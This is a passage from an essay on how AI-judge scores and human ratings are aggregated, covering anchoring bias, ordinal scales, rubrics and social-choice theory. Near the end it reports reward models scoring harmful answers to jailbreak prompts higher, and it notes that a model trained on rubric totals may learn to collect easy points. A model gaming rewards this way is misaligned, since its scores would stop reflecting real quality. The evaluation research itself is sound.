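Some systems have a model revise an answer until a judge accepts it, and the earlier scores can remain in the judge's prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score affects the next one. They asked eight models to score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Some prompts contained only the task, the answer and the criteria. Others also presented the answer as a revision and included the attempt number and an earlier score. The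 experimenters drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it had nothing to do with the answer.

With the extra information, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points, and it passed 22 percentage points fewer answers. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points, and it passed 14 percentage points fewer. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores barely changed. A small change can matter when many answers are near the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by only 0.07 points, but it passed nearly 6 percentage points fewer answers.

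Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 with no extra information to 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 when it also gave the attempt number and an earlier score. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, by contrast, people who saw a higher number gave higher estimates.

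This suggests that the extra information works as a cue about quality as much as a pull towards a number. A score below the pass mark implies that a judge rejected an earlier version, and it is reasonable to expect a revision of a rejected text to still have some problems. GPT-4.1 couldn't have known that the score was random. The prompt also added the attempt number along with the score, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the score alone.

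The size of the earlier score did matter when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27 points. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score removed nearly all of this effect, but the summary still scored 0.46 points lower than it did without the extra information, about the same drop as without the instruction. The instruction seems to have stopped the model from moving its score towards the earlier number, but not from treating the extra information as a sign of the summary's quality, although this result comes from one model and one text.

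Replacing numbers with categories doesn't solve the problem. In another test, GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories, including "compliant". When the prompt included an incorrect earlier label, the model switched to that label in 17 of the 167 cases it had previously judged correctly. The simplest fix is to leave earlier labels out of the prompt.

### Using all the judge's probabilities

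Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose a judge gives two answers a 60% probability of a 4. For the first answer, the other 40% is on 5, and for the second it is on 3. If the judge writes the most likely score, both get a 4. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use the expected score instead:

expected score = Σ *s* × *P*(*s*),

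where *P*(*s*) is the probability of score *s*. The first answer then gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4, and the second gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. The method also asks the judge to use a finer scale, such as 100 points, and converts the result back to the original range.

With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced the share of pairs on which scores and direct comparisons disagreed from 23.3% to 14.9%. Wang and colleagues count a tie under one method and a winner under the other as a disagreement. Expected scores are rarely exactly equal, so part of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties.

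Using the expected score again assumes that the steps between scores are equal. A judge evenly split between 3 and 5 gives the same expected score as a judge certain of a 4, which is right only if going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5.

Some summaries of the probabilities don't need equal steps between scores. The median score remains the median under any recoding that preserves order. The probability that one answer would score higher than another also stays the same, if the judge scores each separately. The probability of a score of at least 7 needs only an order and a pass mark, which is why Lyu and Thompson could estimate acceptance rates without assuming anything about step size.

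Developers who can't see a model's probabilities can ask for several scores and average them. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score sets of four answers from 1 to 10, where only one answer in each set was correct. With one score per answer, the correct answer ranked first 71.7% of the time, and 20.4% of the sets ended in a tie. Averaging eight scores raised the first figure to 81.5% and cut ties to 4.5%. Adding a scored example to the prompt raised accuracy by one or two percentage points with single scores but made no real difference after averaging. These results show that averaging removes noise from the order, but not that the steps between scores are equal, because the test only measures which answer scores highest.

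### Comparisons are easier to sway

An AI judge's scores may depend on the range and the prompt, but its judgments of which of two answers is better can also be inconsistent. Wang and colleagues looked for contradictions in groups of five answers, where A beat B and B beat C but A didn't beat C, or where A tied with B and B tied with C but A and C didn't tie. With GPT-4o as the judge, 24.3% of the groups contained a contradiction, and with Llama-3.1-70B, 15.2% did. Most of the contradictions involved ties, which Wang and colleagues recorded whenever the verdict changed after they swapped the order of the answers. Combining the judge's probabilities from both orders and taking the most likely verdict reduced GPT-4o's figure to 6.0%.

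Comparisons can also give more weight to superficial features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. On average across four open-weight judges, the rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, and in about 9% when it scored them separately from 1 to 7. Some rewrites may have been real improvements, but that wouldn't explain the difference, because the judges saw the same rewrites under both methods.

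In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that both followed every formatting instruction, and told the judges to consider only whether the answers followed those instructions. The correct verdict was therefore a tie. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the judge, but when they compared the two directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%. A judge that sees two answers together may look for any difference to choose between them.

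Separate scores are steadier partly because they are less sensitive. If a judge gave every answer a 5, its scores would not change in response to a confident tone or a dangerous mistake. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this in Lyu and Thompson's study, where it scored the two items differently in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had scored differently. The ties in Lail and Markham's experiment were also failures, because each set contained one correct answer and three incorrect ones.

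## What does an average score mean when the steps may be unequal?

In the example of two assistants with two ratings each, changing the numbers while keeping their order reversed which assistant had the higher average. Collecting thousands of scores removes most of the luck from an average, but it doesn't show how large the steps between scores are. Suppose for now that every judge uses the scale the same way, so that unequal steps are the only problem. Economists have argued about this case for years, because many surveys measure happiness by asking people to pick one of a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy".

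### How two averages can trade places

Bond and Lang (2014) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that happiness surveys can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They assume, as the ordered probit model does, that each response depends on which thresholds a person's hidden level of happiness falls between. Stretching part of the hidden scale and moving the thresholds with it leaves every response the same, but it can change which group has the higher mean. The responses can't show which version of the scale is right, so they can't settle which group is happier on average.

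Suppose the quality of assistant A's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, while B's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A is better on average. Now replace every quality *x* with *e*<sup>*x*</sup>. If *x* is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of *e*<sup>*x*</sup> is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the new means are

- A: exp(0.3 + 0.5) = exp(0.8) = 2.2
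- B: exp(0 + 1.125) = exp(1.125) = 3.1.

B now leads, although all the answers are still in the same order. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, and more of B's answers are there. A weaker stretch would also work, since replacing *x* with *e*<sup>*cx*</sup> puts B ahead whenever *c* is above 0.48. If the assistant with the higher mean also had the larger spread, we could reverse the result by stretching the bottom of the scale instead, with −*e*<sup>−*cx*</sup>.

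The reversal is possible because the two distributions cross. A has the larger share of answers above any quality level below 0.9, while B has the larger share above any level higher than 0.9. Bond and Lang prove that two distributions always cross if they have the same general shape, such as the normal curve, have no upper or lower limit, and differ in spread. Some order-preserving recoding then reverses the means. Two estimated spreads are practically never identical, so under these assumptions a reversal is nearly always possible. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes a difference in spread easier to see.

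### When no relabeling can reverse the result

Suppose two judges sort the same answers into three categories. Both call an answer bad if its quality is below 0, but the lenient judge calls an answer good at 0.5 or above, while the strict judge requires at least 1.5. The table shows the results for each judge.

| | Bad | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge, assistant A | 38.2% | 19.7% | 42.1% |
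| Lenient judge, assistant B | 50.0% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Strict judge, assistant A | 38.2% | 50.3% | 11.5% |
| Strict judge, assistant B | 50.0% | 34.1% | 15.9% |

If the three categories get the scores *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub>, an assistant's average is

*h*<sub>1</sub> + (*h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (share at least acceptable) + (*h*<sub>3</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>) × (share good).

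The lenient judge rates 61.8% of A's answers at least acceptable, compared with 50.0% of B's, and 42.1% of A's answers good, compared with 36.9% of B's. A therefore has the higher average whatever the sizes of the step up to acceptable and the step from acceptable to good. This is called first-order stochastic dominance, which means that A's share of answers at or above each level is at least as large as B's, and larger for at least one level.

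With the strict judge, A still has more answers that are at least acceptable, but B has more good ones. A's lead in average score is 0.118 times the step from bad to acceptable minus 0.044 times the step from acceptable to good, so B leads once the second step is more than 2.7 times the first. If the ratings are scored 1, 2 and 3, A averages 1.73 and B averages 1.66. If they are scored 1, 2 and 5, B averages 1.98 and A averages 1.96.

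The lenient judge's table isn't conclusive, because B came out ahead on the same answers after the exponential recoding. B's advantage comes from answers above 0.9, and the lenient judge puts all of those in the top category along with many weaker answers. Recoding the hidden quality can reverse A's lead, which relabeling the categories can't do, because recoding also changes the distances between answers in the same category.

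### Nine findings about happiness

Bond and Lang (2018) tested nine well-known findings in an appendix to a later version of the paper, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None of the data were enough to rank the groups without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. Assuming a normal distribution gives a ranking, but exponential recodings like the one above can reverse it. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) report reversing standard results in all nine areas with recodings they consider plausible.

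If we assume that happiness is normally distributed, one extra percentage point of unemployment is estimated to lower average happiness in European countries as much as 1.73 extra points of inflation. If we stretch the top of the scale slightly, a point of each lowers average happiness equally. If we stretch it until happiness is about as unequal as American incomes, the estimated effect of unemployment on average happiness becomes positive, though not statistically significant.

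Rankings of countries changed even more. When Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale until happiness in the average country was as skewed as American wealth, Nigeria ranked as the happiest country in their data. When they stretched the bottom just as much, it ranked as the least happy. Nigerians' answers are unusually spread out, so stretching either end of the scale changes Nigeria's average more than other countries' averages.

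### How unequal must the steps be?

These results show that a reversal is possible, but not that the recoding behind it is believable. The online essay *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* points out that steps can be slightly or very unequal, so it matters how unequal they are.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) show in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that relabeling the categories can reverse a result only if the change being studied raises the share of people at or below one category and lowers the share at or below another. The change must therefore make some people happier and others less happy. If the shares at or below each category all move in the same direction, as with the lenient judge, no relabeling can reverse the result.

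They then analyzed 557,999 responses from a German survey that asks about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. No relabeling could reverse the negative effect of unemployment. The same was true of the positive effect of income once they controlled for other differences between people. When they left out those controls and compared each person only with themselves over time, reversing the effect of income required every step to be at least 4.2 times as large as the one below it. Even if each step were only about 2.7 times the last, the step from 9 to 10 would be over 8,000 times the step from 0 to 1. They found a reversal plausible only for the effect of having children, which was already almost zero.

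Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on differences within a category "highly speculative", because nothing in the responses shows that those differences exist. They also doubt that happiness is as skewed as income, since extra money seems to add less and less happiness. But they accept that uneven steps are more of a problem on three-category scales, which several of Bond and Lang's examples use.

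Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured the steps more directly. British and American adults rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had been in their minds. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarize each person's steps as

*C* = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest possible standard deviation).

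Equal steps give a *C* of 0. If one step covers the whole scale and the others have no size, *C* is 1. The average *C* was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few people had a *C* above 0.5. Sliders may encourage people to space the steps evenly, but other methods gave similar averages, from 0.12 to 0.24. One of these methods compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height.

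Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but the steps can still differ noticeably. On a scale from 0 to 10, a *C* of 0.17 means that the standard deviation of the step sizes is about half the average step. Reversing the strict judge's result requires a *C* of 0.46, so a developer who trusts these figures would still conclude that A is better.

### Signs survive better than sizes

Kaiser and Lepinteur also reran the analyses of wellbeing in 73 economics papers, with 28,522 estimates in total. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some order-preserving relabeling. When *C* was capped at 0.15 to 0.20, about the average in the survey, the share fell to 25%. Of the estimates that the papers' conclusions depended on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level, virtually none changed sign within that limit.

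This strongly supports the usual defense of averages, that moderately uneven steps rarely change which group has the higher average. But about 85% of the estimates that were only just significant, with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05, could lose significance under a relabeling that mild.

It also doesn't protect claims about size. In American survey data, someone with a median income would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed, if the steps are equal. If *C* is 0.2, the amount can be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Kaiser and Vendrik found an even wider range in the German data. The same problem affects a developer's claim that one update improved an assistant twice as much as another, or that a gain in helpfulness outweighs a loss in honesty, because both claims depend on ratios between steps.

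The dispute over differences within categories is harder to settle for AI systems. Kaiser and Lepinteur report that measuring life satisfaction in categories and on a continuous scale gave nearly identical results, so the categories in that survey seem to conceal little variation. But when GPT-5-mini scored answers to Arena-Hard from 0 to 5, it gave most of them the top score, and those answers may differ greatly in quality. AI judges are also biased toward certain numbers, so the step sizes people reported for their own life satisfaction may not apply to the judges' scores.

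### False alarms, misses and inversions

Averages can also mislead because, as Liddell and Kruschke (2018) show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, treating ordinal categories as ordinary numbers can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse one. According to *Ordinal Models*, an online introduction to the subject, they surveyed 68 psychology articles that analyzed ordinal data, and every one treated the categories this way.

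We can reproduce all three errors on a five-point scale with evenly spaced thresholds (1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5). One assistant's answers are consistent in quality, and another's vary widely. The table gives the average rating of the consistent assistant and of three possible versions of the erratic one.

| | Mean quality | Standard deviation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
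| Erratic, version 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| Erratic, version 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 4.23 |
| Erratic, version 3 | 5.6 | 2 | 4.48 |

Version 1 has the same mean quality as the consistent assistant but a rating half a point lower, which is a false alarm. Version 2 is better on average but has a lower rating, which is an inversion. Version 3 is better by more than a full point, but the ratings don't show the difference. An erratic assistant's worst answers can lower its average rating a lot, but its best answers can't be rated above 5.

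Liddell and Kruschke also show that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem. If every item has the same ceiling, so does the average. They recommend fitting an ordered probit model with a separate spread for each group. In one of their examples, which compares star ratings of two films, this model and a standard comparison of averages strongly favored different films. The ordered probit model fit the ratings much better.

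But these are errors only if the mean of the hidden, normally distributed quality is the right thing to measure. If an answer that earns a 5 already gives users everything they need, quality above 4.5 doesn't help them, and the average rating may be the better guide. The recommended model can also give strange results. In an example from Bond and Lang, 20% of group A are very happy, 25% are pretty happy and 55% are not too happy, compared with 15%, 30% and 55% of group B. A has more very happy people and the same share who are not too happy, so every relabeling that keeps the answers in order gives A the higher average. Yet a normal model with thresholds at 0 and 1 gives A a mean of −0.18 and B a mean of −0.14. The model fits A's extra "very happy" answers with a larger spread, and because more than half of each group is below 0, a larger spread lowers the mean.

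*Ordinal Models* acknowledges that nobody knows how often the two kinds of analysis lead to different conclusions in practice. The risk is greatest when scores pile up at one end of the scale and the groups differ in spread. Scores in evaluations of AI systems often pile up this way, and a developer can check whether the groups differ in spread by looking at the share of scores in each category.

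### Adding up a rubric

Many evaluations replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well AI systems answer health questions, physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total divided by the highest possible total. Developers also use such totals as rewards in training.

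A criterion that an answer either meets or doesn't has only one step, so it can't have unequal steps. The assumption about size is instead in how many points each criterion is worth. Here is an invented rubric for the question about treating a minor burn.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends cool running water | 6 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 |
| Explains how to cover the burn | 3 |
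| Says to continue cooling for 20 minutes | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 1 |

An answer that only recommends cool water for a burn gets 6 points. An answer that leaves out the water but says when to see a doctor and how to cover the burn gets 7. If recommending water were worth 9 points, the criteria would still be in the same order of importance, but the first answer would score higher. Adding points assumes that they are exchangeable, so that 4 points for one criterion and 3 for another make up for a missing 6.

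Some comparisons don't depend on the exact points. Suppose one answer recommends water and explains how to cover the burn, while another says when to see a doctor and how long to cool the burn. Only the first answer meets the most important criterion. Each meets one of the top two, the first meets two of the top three while the second meets one, and each meets two of the top four. Because the first answer never meets fewer criteria in these counts, it can't score lower under any positive points that keep the criteria in the same order. This test is the rubric's version of stochastic dominance. The answer that only recommends water fails it against its rival, because it meets one of the top three criteria and the rival meets two.

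Adding points also assumes that each criterion is worth the same whatever else the answer says. An answer that says to hold ice on a burn for 20 minutes gets 2 points for the duration, even though the duration makes that advice more dangerous. This violates the independence condition of conjoint measurement, since no fixed number of points for the duration can be right for both water and ice. The rubric's author can fix this case by combining the two criteria into one, "says to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes". But a rubric with many criteria has far more possible combinations than an author can check.

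Even with negative points, an answer can make up for bad advice with good points elsewhere. If it loses 5 points for recommending butter, it can win them back by saying when to see a doctor and using plain language. An author who thinks nothing makes up for dangerous advice needs a separate rule that fails any answer containing it, whatever the total. The choice of points matters more when the scores are used for training, because a model that can't easily earn the 6 points for the right treatment may learn to collect smaller ones that are easier to get.

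Dividing by the highest possible total also assumes that a full score is worth the same on every question. The 6 points for cool water are 37.5% of the 16 available here, but would be 10% of a rubric with 60. Averaging the percentages makes the same advice count almost four times as much in the 16-point rubric as in the 60-point one, even if it matters equally to both users.

### Medians, shares and whole distributions

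A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by reporting something other than an average. The median, the score of the middle answer, stays with the same answer under any order-preserving recoding. In the example with two normal distributions, A's median is 0.3 and B's is 0. After the exponential recoding they are 1.35 and 1, so A is still ahead. (With an even number of answers, the usual median averages the middle two, which brings back the assumption about steps unless they are equal.)

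The median doesn't depend on how far above or below it the other answers are. If an assistant's median is 4 and 10% of its answers drop from a 3 to a fatal 1, the median is still 4. Two quite different assistants will also often have the same median on a five-point scale.

The share of answers at or above a threshold is more useful when the threshold has a practical meaning, such as "safe to send without checking". It needs a fixed standard, and it treats all answers on the same side of the threshold as equally good. This share is an average in which answers below the threshold score 0 and all others score 1. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, that scale has a *C* of 1, the most uneven possible. So the developer still makes a judgment about the steps by choosing the threshold. In the strict judge's table, A leads by 61.8% to 50.0% if the threshold is "acceptable", but B leads by 15.9% to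 11.5% if it is "good".

Publishing the share of answers in every category requires only that the categories are in order and that the judge applies them consistently. It doesn't always produce a winner, but readers can see whether one assistant dominates the other. If neither does, they can work out how unequal the steps would have to be to change the result. For the strict judge, the second step would have to be 2.7 times as large as the first, and someone who knows what "acceptable" and "good" answers look like can judge whether the difference is that large.

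## Can ratings from different people be added together?

Averaging ratings from several people requires more than equal steps on each person's scale. Suppose raters P and Q both space their scores evenly, and each rates two answers, X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater P | 5 | 1 |
| Rater Q | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |
| Rater Q, tripled | 6 | 12 |
| New total | 11 | 13 |

Suppose P rates X 5 and Y 1, while Q rates X 2 and Y 4. Adding the ratings puts X ahead by 7 to 5. But if Q's scores are on an interval scale, tripling them loses no information, and Y then leads by 13 to 11. P prefers X by four points and Q prefers Y by two, so Y should win only if one of Q's points is worth more than two of P's, which we can't tell from their scores.

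### What the numbers can have in common

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen published a framework for problems like this. Like Stevens, he classified numbers by which recodings keep all their information, but for a whole group of people at once. The table gives five of the cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes.

| Type of numbers | Recodings that lose no information | A rule they allow |
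|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | Any order-preserving recoding, different for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Cardinal, not comparable | A different multiple and constant for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Cardinal, comparable units | The same multiple for everyone, but different constants | Choose the highest total |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | The same order-preserving recoding for everyone | Choose the option that is best for whoever is worst off |
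| Ordinal, comparable zero | Any order-preserving recoding that leaves zero at zero | Choose the option that leaves the fewest people below zero |

The last two rules don't need equal steps. If levels are comparable, X's lowest score, the 2 from Q, is better than Y's lowest, the 1 from P, so X wins under the rule based only on the worst-off person. A comparable zero works like a shared pass mark. If both raters mean "acceptable" by a 3, each answer falls below that mark for one person, so the two tie.

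Arrow's conditions come from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining people's rankings into one. He wanted a rule that works for any set of rankings and always produces a complete, transitive order. If everyone prefers X to Y, the rule should rank X higher. How it ranks X against Y should depend only on how each person ranks X against Y, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No single person's ranking should always decide the result. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions.

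Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when each person rates options on their own interval scale. Under Arrow's independence condition, a rule comparing X with Y may use only each person's ratings of those two options. Suppose P rates X 5 and Y 1. The zero and unit of an interval scale are arbitrary, so we can change them to turn P's ratings into any other pair in the same order, such as 5 and 4.9. The ratings therefore show only that P prefers X, which a ranking already shows. An interval scale adds information only when we compare one gap between ratings with another, and one person's ratings of two options contain only one gap.

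If units are comparable, we can compare P's gap with Q's, and a total makes sense. Recoding each person's score *u<sub>i</sub>* to *au<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*, with the same positive *a* for everyone, changes an option's total to

*a* × (old total) + (sum of the *b<sub>i</sub>*).

Every option's total changes in the same way, so the order of the totals stays the same. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that using such richer information is the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. This approach still requires a justification for the common unit.

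### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi seemed to derive a sum without assuming a common unit. Suppose every user of an assistant ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does the developer who decides on their behalf. Suppose also that the developer respects unanimity. If every user finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the developer, and if at least one user also strictly prefers it, the developer does too. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem then shows that the developer's utility for any lottery *p* has the form

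*v*<sub>0</sub>(*p*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) + … + *w<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>*(*p*) + *c*,

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is user *i*'s utility, *c* is a constant and the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* are positive. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, add a condition that makes the weights unique: for each user, there must be two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent and that user is not.

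The theorem holds because unanimity makes the developer indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the users are, so the developer's utility can depend only on theirs. For each user and for the developer, the utility of a 50–50 mixture of two lotteries is also the average of the two lotteries' utilities. A weighted sum preserves these averages, but a formula that squared the users' utilities or multiplied them together would not.

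But setting the weights means comparing utilities between people. If we triple Q's utilities and divide Q's weight by three, the developer's ranking stays the same. With a weight of 1 for P, X wins if Q's weight is below 2 and Y wins if it is above 2, and Harsanyi's axioms allow either.

Harsanyi took his result as a defense of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being, and the economist John Weymark later formalized the objection. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, as it was for the rater who disliked risk. One policy gives two people a well-being of 0.49 each, and another gives one person 1 and the other 0. The first policy has more total utility (1.4 versus 1) but less total well-being (0.98 versus 1). Maximizing total utility would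 then favor equality more than a utilitarian would.

Harsanyi dismissed Sen's position as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", because Sen would add up the utilities but refuse to call them welfare. Greaves offers a better defense of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity, so von Neumann–Morgenstern utility could not differ from it in any precise way. Harsanyi could use gambles to make the word precise, and then ask whether utilitarianism is true. She accepts, though, that his theorem supports only a weighted sum.

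Greaves may be right about the word, but a developer still has to choose a scale. Values based on direct comparisons of gaps, the starting point for Suppes and Winet, may differ from values based on gambles. If so, the two totals can favor different answers.

### Putting everyone on the same range

Rescaling each person's scores is one way to get a common unit, but whether that is right depends on what the scores are about. If P and Q are both estimating how accurate an answer is, a difference in the size of their points is measurement error, but if each is reporting how much the answer matters to them, the difference may reflect that one of them cares more.

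Karni and Weymark defend a rule called relative utilitarianism, which assigns each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds everyone's utilities together. Under their central axiom, if two people have opposing preferences of equal strength on this scale and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. They acknowledge that this is a normative judgment, which treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

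That judgment can erase real differences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose five students rate two versions of an answer from 1 to 10.

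| | With grant information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four high-income students | 8 | 9 |
| One low-income student | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 38 |
| Total after rescaling each student to 0–1 | 1 | 4 |

After rescaling, a small annoyance for a high-income student counts as much as another student losing the chance to afford college. Adding the original ratings avoids this, but it lets anyone gain influence by exaggerating. It also gives great power to a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are strong enough to outweigh everyone else's.

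Sen pointed out that the 0-to-1 rule isn't the only one that looks fair. For example, we could give each person's worst option a 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. Another common rule, standardizing, subtracts each rater's mean and divides by that rater's standard deviation. The choice of rule can decide the winner. Suppose P gives five answers a 5 and five a 1, while Q gives one answer a 5, one a 1 and the other eight a 3. P and Q disagree about X and Y.

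| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores from P and Q | 5 and 3 | 1 and 5 |
| Total after rescaling to 0–1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Total after standardizing | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 2.24 = 1.24 |

Both raters use the whole scale, so rescaling to 0–1 leaves the relative size of their points unchanged. Standardizing makes Q's points count more, because Q rarely gives anything but a 3. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer equalizing the variance, as standardizing does. They argue that equalizing the range gives too much influence to anyone who puts nearly everything into two categories, and that equal variance comes closest to giving everyone an "equal say". They developed the argument mainly for weighing moral theories against each other.

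They also distinguish three reasons for using such a rule. A developer might believe that people's preferences have equal ranges or variances. Or the developer might think that some people care more, but that everyone should have the same influence anyway. Or the developer might think that there is no fact about who cares more, and that people need a common scale to reach an agreement. The first reason is a factual claim that could be false, while the other two are about fairness.

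Rescaling also makes the result depend on which answers people rated. In the opening example, rescaling P's and Q's ratings to 0–1 produces a tie, because each person gives one answer a 1 and the other a 0. If we add an answer Z, which P rates 3 and Q rates 1, Q's ratings now run from 1 to 4. Q's rescaled score for X rises from 0 to one third, and X beats Y by 1.33 to 1, even though Z comes last and nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) accept this violation of Arrow's independence condition so that they can judge how strongly people prefer one option to another by comparing both with further options.

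The problem is worse if a developer rescales separately for each decision. With only two answers, rescaling gives 1 to the answer each rater prefers and 0 to the other, so the total is a majority vote. Suppose three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Rescaling over everything a rater has scored avoids these cycles. But if P happened to get better answers than Q, standardizing removes that difference in quality along with any difference in how severely they rate.

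Taking the median of several raters' scores limits the effect of exaggeration without rescaling. If five people grade an answer A, B, B, E and E, the median is B, and neither person who gave it a B could raise the result by switching to an A. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed electing candidates this way. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, grades need to mean the same thing to all voters. If one person's B is another's E, the median mixes different standards just as a mean does.

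### Pooled comparisons are a kind of voting

A developer who collects comparisons instead of ratings still has to combine the votes of people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes that there are unlimited votes, that every pair comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

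This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every answer faces the same opponents equally often, an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

In the college example, the version without grant information wins 80% of the votes. Now suppose the developer adds four vague answers to the pool. The high-income students rank all four below both original versions, while the low-income student ranks them below the version with grant information but above the one without it. If every student compares every pair once, the version with grant information wins 21 of its 25 comparisons and the version without it wins 20. The reward model now gives the version with grant information the higher score, although the students still vote four to one against it when they compare the two versions directly.

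Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile, where a percentile is the answer's position in one person's ranking of all the answers in the pool. Pooling comparisons is therefore another way of putting people on a common scale. Moving an answer up one place in a person's ranking counts the same for everyone, however much each person cares. This reduces the weight of very strong preferences, which hurts the low-income student but would also limit the influence of a small group of fanatics.

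The Borda count ranks answers by average utility if people's differences from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. This condition fails when an answer is vital to a few people and a minor matter to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without some such condition, any method that turns pooled comparisons into one set of scores will get the order of average utilities wrong for some population, even with unlimited votes.

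The same thing happens when the votes follow different standards. In an Anthropic dataset, labelers chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness votes and 25.1% for one trained on both.

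They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of that range reduced the figure to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Keeping the range makes the disagreement visible, but judging answers by the bottom of it is again a choice about whose objections count most.

### How far can comparisons fall short?

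Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce average utility. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

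The model assigns each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Users vote according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility between two answers multiplied by β. A higher β means more consistent votes. With β = 5, a user whose utilities for two answers are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The model assumes that utilities have a common unit and a real zero, because otherwise the ratio of two average utilities would be meaningless.

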